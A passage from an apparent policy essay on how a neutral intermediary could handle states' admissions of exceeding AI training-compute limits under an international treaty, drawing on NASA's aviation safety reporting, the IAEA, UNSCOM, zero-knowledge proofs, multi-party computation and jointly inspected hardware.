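| The state exceeded the limit and has corrected the breach | A forbidden run of unknown size | The run has stopped and the state can't use the model |

The first message contains the least information but could provoke the strongest response, because it gives a frightened rival no upper bound on the breach. The size band is more useful to a rival that had feared something worse. The third message gives the most useful assurance, provided the treaty defines "corrected" strictly. It should mean at least that the run has stopped, inspectors have sealed the model and the chips are being monitored. Even then, the state's researchers keep what they learned.

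All three messages reveal that a breach took place. The intermediary could avoid this by stating each quarter, for every state, that it knows of no uncorrected breach. A state that had admitted and corrected a breach would then get the same statement as one that had never exceeded a limit.

An intermediary's statement that it knows of no uncorrected breach still gives rivals some information. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a state is in breach on the reporting date, and that the intermediary would know of half of such breaches. If the statement appears, the rival should lower its estimate to about 5 percent (5 in 95). If it doesn't appear, the rival knows there is an uncorrected breach. A state that has confessed therefore has a good reason to finish the correction before the next reporting date.

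Keeping a breach secret limits the penalty, because the other parties would notice a large cut in the state's permitted training or a suspension of its voting rights. The intermediary could impose only mild penalties, which would deter fewer breaches. Other parties would also never learn how often states exceed the limits. A reasonable compromise would be to use the routine statement for breaches that the state corrects on time, and to release the size band if the rival makes a formal complaint. By then the rival is already suspicious, and an upper bound on the breach's size is most likely to calm it. The treaty should specify in advance which message applies, because if a state could choose, rivals would suspect it of picking the vaguest message to hide a large breach.

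### Pilots who report to NASA

American aviation has used a human intermediary for fifty years. In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Dulles airport misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and flew into a mountain. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

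The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, had already tried to collect such reports itself. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* describes a policy, in force from 1968 to the end of 1971, that gave immunity to people who reported near collisions to the agency. The FAA started a broader programme in 1975, but many people in aviation distrusted its intentions. In April 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began to receive the reports instead. The FAA pays for this Aviation Safety Reporting System and offers the incentives to use it.

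According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days, and one may telephone the reporter to clarify details. NASA then removes everything that could identify the reporter, sends back the part of the form with their name and the date of receipt as proof of filing, and destroys the original.

A pilot may need that proof because the FAA waives punishment only if the pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it. The violation must also have been inadvertent and must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. In addition, the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. If the pilot meets these conditions, the FAA may still record the violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's certificate.

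NASA received about 400 reports a month in the system's early days and 106,087 in all of 2023, and it put the total at more than 2.3 million by April 2026. From these it has issued over 8,150 safety alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Some had visible results. After one alert in 2023, for example, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge and move a painted cross that pilots found hard to identify in bad weather. NASA also claims considerable influence on the 1981 rule against distracting activity in the cockpit at critical moments of a flight. But it can't order anyone to fix a problem, and it acknowledges that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". The volume of reports shows that pilots trust the intermediary, but it is much weaker evidence that the reports have made flying safer.

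NASA also says that the system has never revealed a reporter's identity. The claim is NASA's own, but people would probably not file a hundred thousand reports a year if the system had a poor record of protecting them.

Anonymity protects pilots because there are so many of them. In February 2026, airline and air-taxi pilots filed 4,695 reports, and thousands of people could have sent any one of them. Only a few states could have sent a report of a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so removing the name would do little to hide the sender. Aggregated reports have the same weakness. An airport can also repaint a confusing marking without knowing who misread it, but inspectors need to know whose model is forbidden before they can seal it.

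The immunity also doesn't cover deliberate violations, which would matter most under a treaty. FAA rules require NASA to pass reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the reporter's identity attached.

Other features would transfer better. The body that receives an admission should be separate from the one that imposes penalties. The intermediary should give the state a dated receipt, like the strip NASA returns. It should also publish its exceptions in advance, as the FAA and NASA do, so that a state knows which admissions the intermediary would have to pass on in full.

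### Nuclear inspectors and their secrets

The IAEA is a closer model because it keeps secrets for states. Its standard safeguards agreements forbid it to share what it learns through inspections with any state, though its governing board and staff may receive what they need for their work. Staff may not take instructions from governments, and their duty of confidentiality continues after they leave.

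Some of the rules prevent the agency from holding certain information at all. If a state considers a plant's design particularly sensitive, inspectors can study the documents on the state's premises and leave them there. A state can also reject a particular inspector. Each year the agency publishes its conclusions with few supporting details, for example that all declared nuclear material in a group of states remained in peaceful use. The routine statement suggested above would be similar.

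The protection weakens when the agency finds something serious. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes that the IAEA can't take action itself. It reports to its board, which can refer a case to the UN Security Council, and 13 of the board's 35 seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology. The details are therefore likely to reach the states most able to exploit them.

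An AI intermediary could avoid this in many cases if the treaty let it approve a correction and grant leniency by itself. It would then need to involve governments only when a state failed to correct the breach. But the rival would give up much control, and would have to believe that the intermediary wasn't working for the other side.

### The UNSCOM affair

UNSCOM, which oversaw most of Iraq's disarmament after 1991, shows how an intermediary can lose that trust. The commission had few resources of its own. Governments lent it most of its specialists and kept paying them, and the United States lent it a U-2 spy plane.

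Iraq hid documents and equipment, so UNSCOM began intercepting Iraqi communications to find out how. The interception made UNSCOM more dependent on American and allied intelligence services. According to newspaper accounts in 1999, American intelligence used UNSCOM's remote monitoring system to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, collected material unrelated to UNSCOM's mandate and did not tell UNSCOM's leaders. Its chairman, Richard Butler, denied that he had let the commission serve any country's intelligence.

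The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and UNSCOM never returned. A year later the Security Council replaced it with a new commission whose staff worked for the UN directly. Iraq had obstructed inspections for years, so the reports of spying were only one cause of the breakdown, but they supported Iraq's long-standing claim that the inspectors were spies.

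An AI intermediary would similarly depend on the rivals for expertise and intelligence. Many of the people best able to judge a large training run work for American or Chinese developers, and the two governments have the best intelligence on each other. The intermediary should employ its own staff on long contracts. It could accept intelligence from governments but should give none in return, and it should let the inspected state examine any equipment it brings. These rules would reduce the risk of another UNSCOM, but a rival that distrusts every available official might prefer a technical system to a person.

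### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and Ben, who is colour-blind, doubts that they differ. Ben holds them behind his back, decides at random whether to swap them, shows them again and asks Anna whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, Ben is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

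To use such a proof in a treaty, a state would first have to commit to a specific set of records. Harack and colleagues describe how it could do this with a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters computed from a file. The string doesn't reveal the file, but if the state later produces a different file, that file's string won't match the original. For example, a state could divide the log of its admitted run into 50,000 segments and publish a commitment to each. The intermediary would pick 50 at random, and the state would reveal only those. If 5 percent of the segments were false, the intermediary would have a 92 percent chance of picking at least one false segment while seeing only a thousandth of the log.

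A zero-knowledge proof could go further and show that the figures in the committed log total between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP without revealing any segment. Some cryptocurrencies already use such proofs to show that a payment is valid while hiding the amount.

Proving that a state performed the training as logged is much harder, because producing a proof usually takes far more computation than the work it covers. If the proof took a thousand times as much, the 10,000 chips that finished the run in 87 days would need about 238 years to produce it. For now, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the arithmetic in a report is correct, but other methods would have to establish that the log is genuine.

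### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their figures. Suppose states A, B and C exceeded a limit by 0, 3 and 1 units. Each splits its figure into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others.

| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
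| A's excess of 0 | 5 | −7 | 2 |
| B's excess of 3 | 4 | 1 | −2 |
| C's excess of 1 | −6 | 3 | 4 |
| Total announced | 3 | −3 | 4 |

Each state adds up the shares it holds and announces the total. The three totals add up to 4, the combined excess, and nobody has seen another state's figure. Real systems choose the shares from such a large range that a single share reveals nothing.

MIT researchers have used multi-party computation with companies that had similar reasons to stay silent. Firms rarely share details of cyberattacks because they fear for their reputations and don't want competitors to learn about their defences. According to Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*, they had often refused to give the data even to a trusted third party, because that party could be hacked. *SCRAM* (de Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020) presents a platform that works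 only on encrypted data.

MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* reported that seven large companies, with an average of 50,000 employees and annual revenues of $24 billion, contributed data on 50 security incidents. The platform calculated which failures had led to the largest losses, and found that three kinds of failure each accounted for more than $1 million in losses. Each company then had to use its own secret key to help unlock this result, which was the only thing the keys could unlock.

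This shows that organisations will submit damaging information to a technical intermediary when they wouldn't trust a human one. But Magrefty's *Advancing SCRAM* (2024) showed that the platform's combined results could reveal sensitive information about individual companies, because encrypting the submissions didn't prevent people from inferring their contents from the results. Magrefty found existing privacy methods inadequate for such small groups and proposed new ones, such as reporting summaries of clusters of similar values. The existing methods would also be inadequate for two leading AI states, which are an even smaller group than the seven companies.

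If a treaty requires every state to help unlock the answer, a state that expects an unwelcome result can refuse. The parties could instead let any four of five key-holders unlock it, but each state would then have to trust the others not to collude against it.

A yes-or-no answer would suit two states better than a total. The rival could enter its intelligence estimate of the run, the confessing state could enter the admitted figure, and the system would report only whether they agreed to within a factor of two. A yes would reassure the rival without exposing its sources or the exact figure. Harack and colleagues suggest a similar system for electricity grids, comparing what a state declares with what others have observed. They warn that a verifier could design its inputs to extract secrets, and that the other side could discover what the verifier already knew.

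The danger grows with the number of questions. If a rival knows that a run used between 10²⁴ and 10²⁸ FLOP and can ask repeatedly whether the total was above a chosen figure, seven answers let it estimate the total to within about 7 percent. The treaty should therefore fix the question and allow each side to ask it once.

### Hardware that both sides have checked

The third technical option is a computer that both sides have inspected and neither controls. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties would build, maintain and guard together. A state would send in its private records. The machines would check them against the earlier commitments, run tests that both sides had approved, and release only the result.

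In the running example, the state would send the centre the 50 chosen segments of its log, with the code and data needed to repeat them. The centre would redo that part of the training and compare the results with the log. The segments make up a thousandth of the run, or about 870 chip-days, so 100 chips could repeat them in about nine days. The centre would then release one line, such as "third size band, log consistent". An intermediary that checks single admissions therefore needs far less computing power than a system that monitors every data centre in a country, and it has the cooperation of a state that wants leniency.

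Both sides would need to trust the machines. Harack and colleagues propose having inspectors check the equipment when it is installed, using sensors to detect later tampering, and paying outsiders who find flaws. They also cite evidence that readings of a chip's power use taken a thousand times a second can leak data even when the chip's security features are on.

No such centre exists. The estimates below come from 2024 and 2025, and all assume a serious effort that governments have not yet made.

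| Component | Estimated readiness | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring devices placed outside the AI chips | Perhaps only several months of focused work | Harack and colleagues |
| One design for a secure processor attached to existing chips | Probably under two years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart |
| Checking rules on data-centre computing at scale | A few years of intense work | Harack and colleagues |
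| New verification features built into AI chips | Several years to design and install in enough chips | Harack and colleagues |
| Computing facilities that rival states both trust | "A tall order", and work must start early | Scher and Thiergart |

Baker and colleagues are also fairly hopeful, but they expect that states could get round most of the hardware methods until research has advanced substantially. One open problem they list bears directly on admissions, because nobody can yet reliably detect code and data designed to pass a partial repeat of a training run. Scher and Thiergart add that the security features of existing chips may not withstand a well-resourced government. Relying on a technical intermediary for the first admissions under a treaty would be unwise, but the parties could test one on routine declarations while human inspectors handled the breaches.

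### Hidden runs, spies and idle chips

None of these tools can show that a state has confessed everything. Even if a proof establishes that the admitted run used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a second run could be continuing on chips the state never declared. Baker and colleagues treat undeclared computing as a separate problem for this reason, and Harack and colleagues similarly note that a state can open one information system to inspection and keep a parallel one secret. To find what the state left out, the parties would depend on chip counts, whistleblowers, interviews and their own intelligence services. The intermediary's message should therefore state which facilities it covers, so that nobody takes it as evidence that the state has confessed everything.

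The intermediary's archive of admissions would also attract spies. Harack and colleagues cite RAND research which found that few institutions, if any, could withstand sustained attack by the most capable states. It would therefore be safer for the intermediary to hold less information. As with sensitive nuclear designs, inspectors could read the file on the state's premises and take away only a cryptographic commitment to it. The intermediary could later prove that the file had not changed, and a thief would find only strings of characters. NASA's practice of destroying the originals would suit closed cases, but while a case is open the parties need the evidence in case the state has lied.

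Finally, correcting a breach can have effects that outsiders notice. A cluster of 10,000 chips uses more than ten megawatts of electricity, so if demand dropped suddenly a week after inspectors arrived, outsiders could easily infer that a cluster had been shut down. A company might also cancel a product it had already promised to customers.

The parties can hide some of these signs by making them common at sites where no one has admitted a breach. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 5 percent chance of a breach at a particular site, and inspectors always visit after an admission. If they also visit one site in ten at random each month, a visit should raise the rival's estimate to about 34 percent. If they visit half of all sites at random, the estimate should rise only to about 10 percent. The state could also move the chips to lawful work instead of leaving them idle.

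However, random visits to half of all sites would be expensive, and no inspection schedule can hide the closure of a well-known project. If correcting a breach would leave obvious signs, the state gains little by hiding the breach's size in its admission. The rival will guess the size anyway, and a range that inspectors have confirmed may be lower than that guess.
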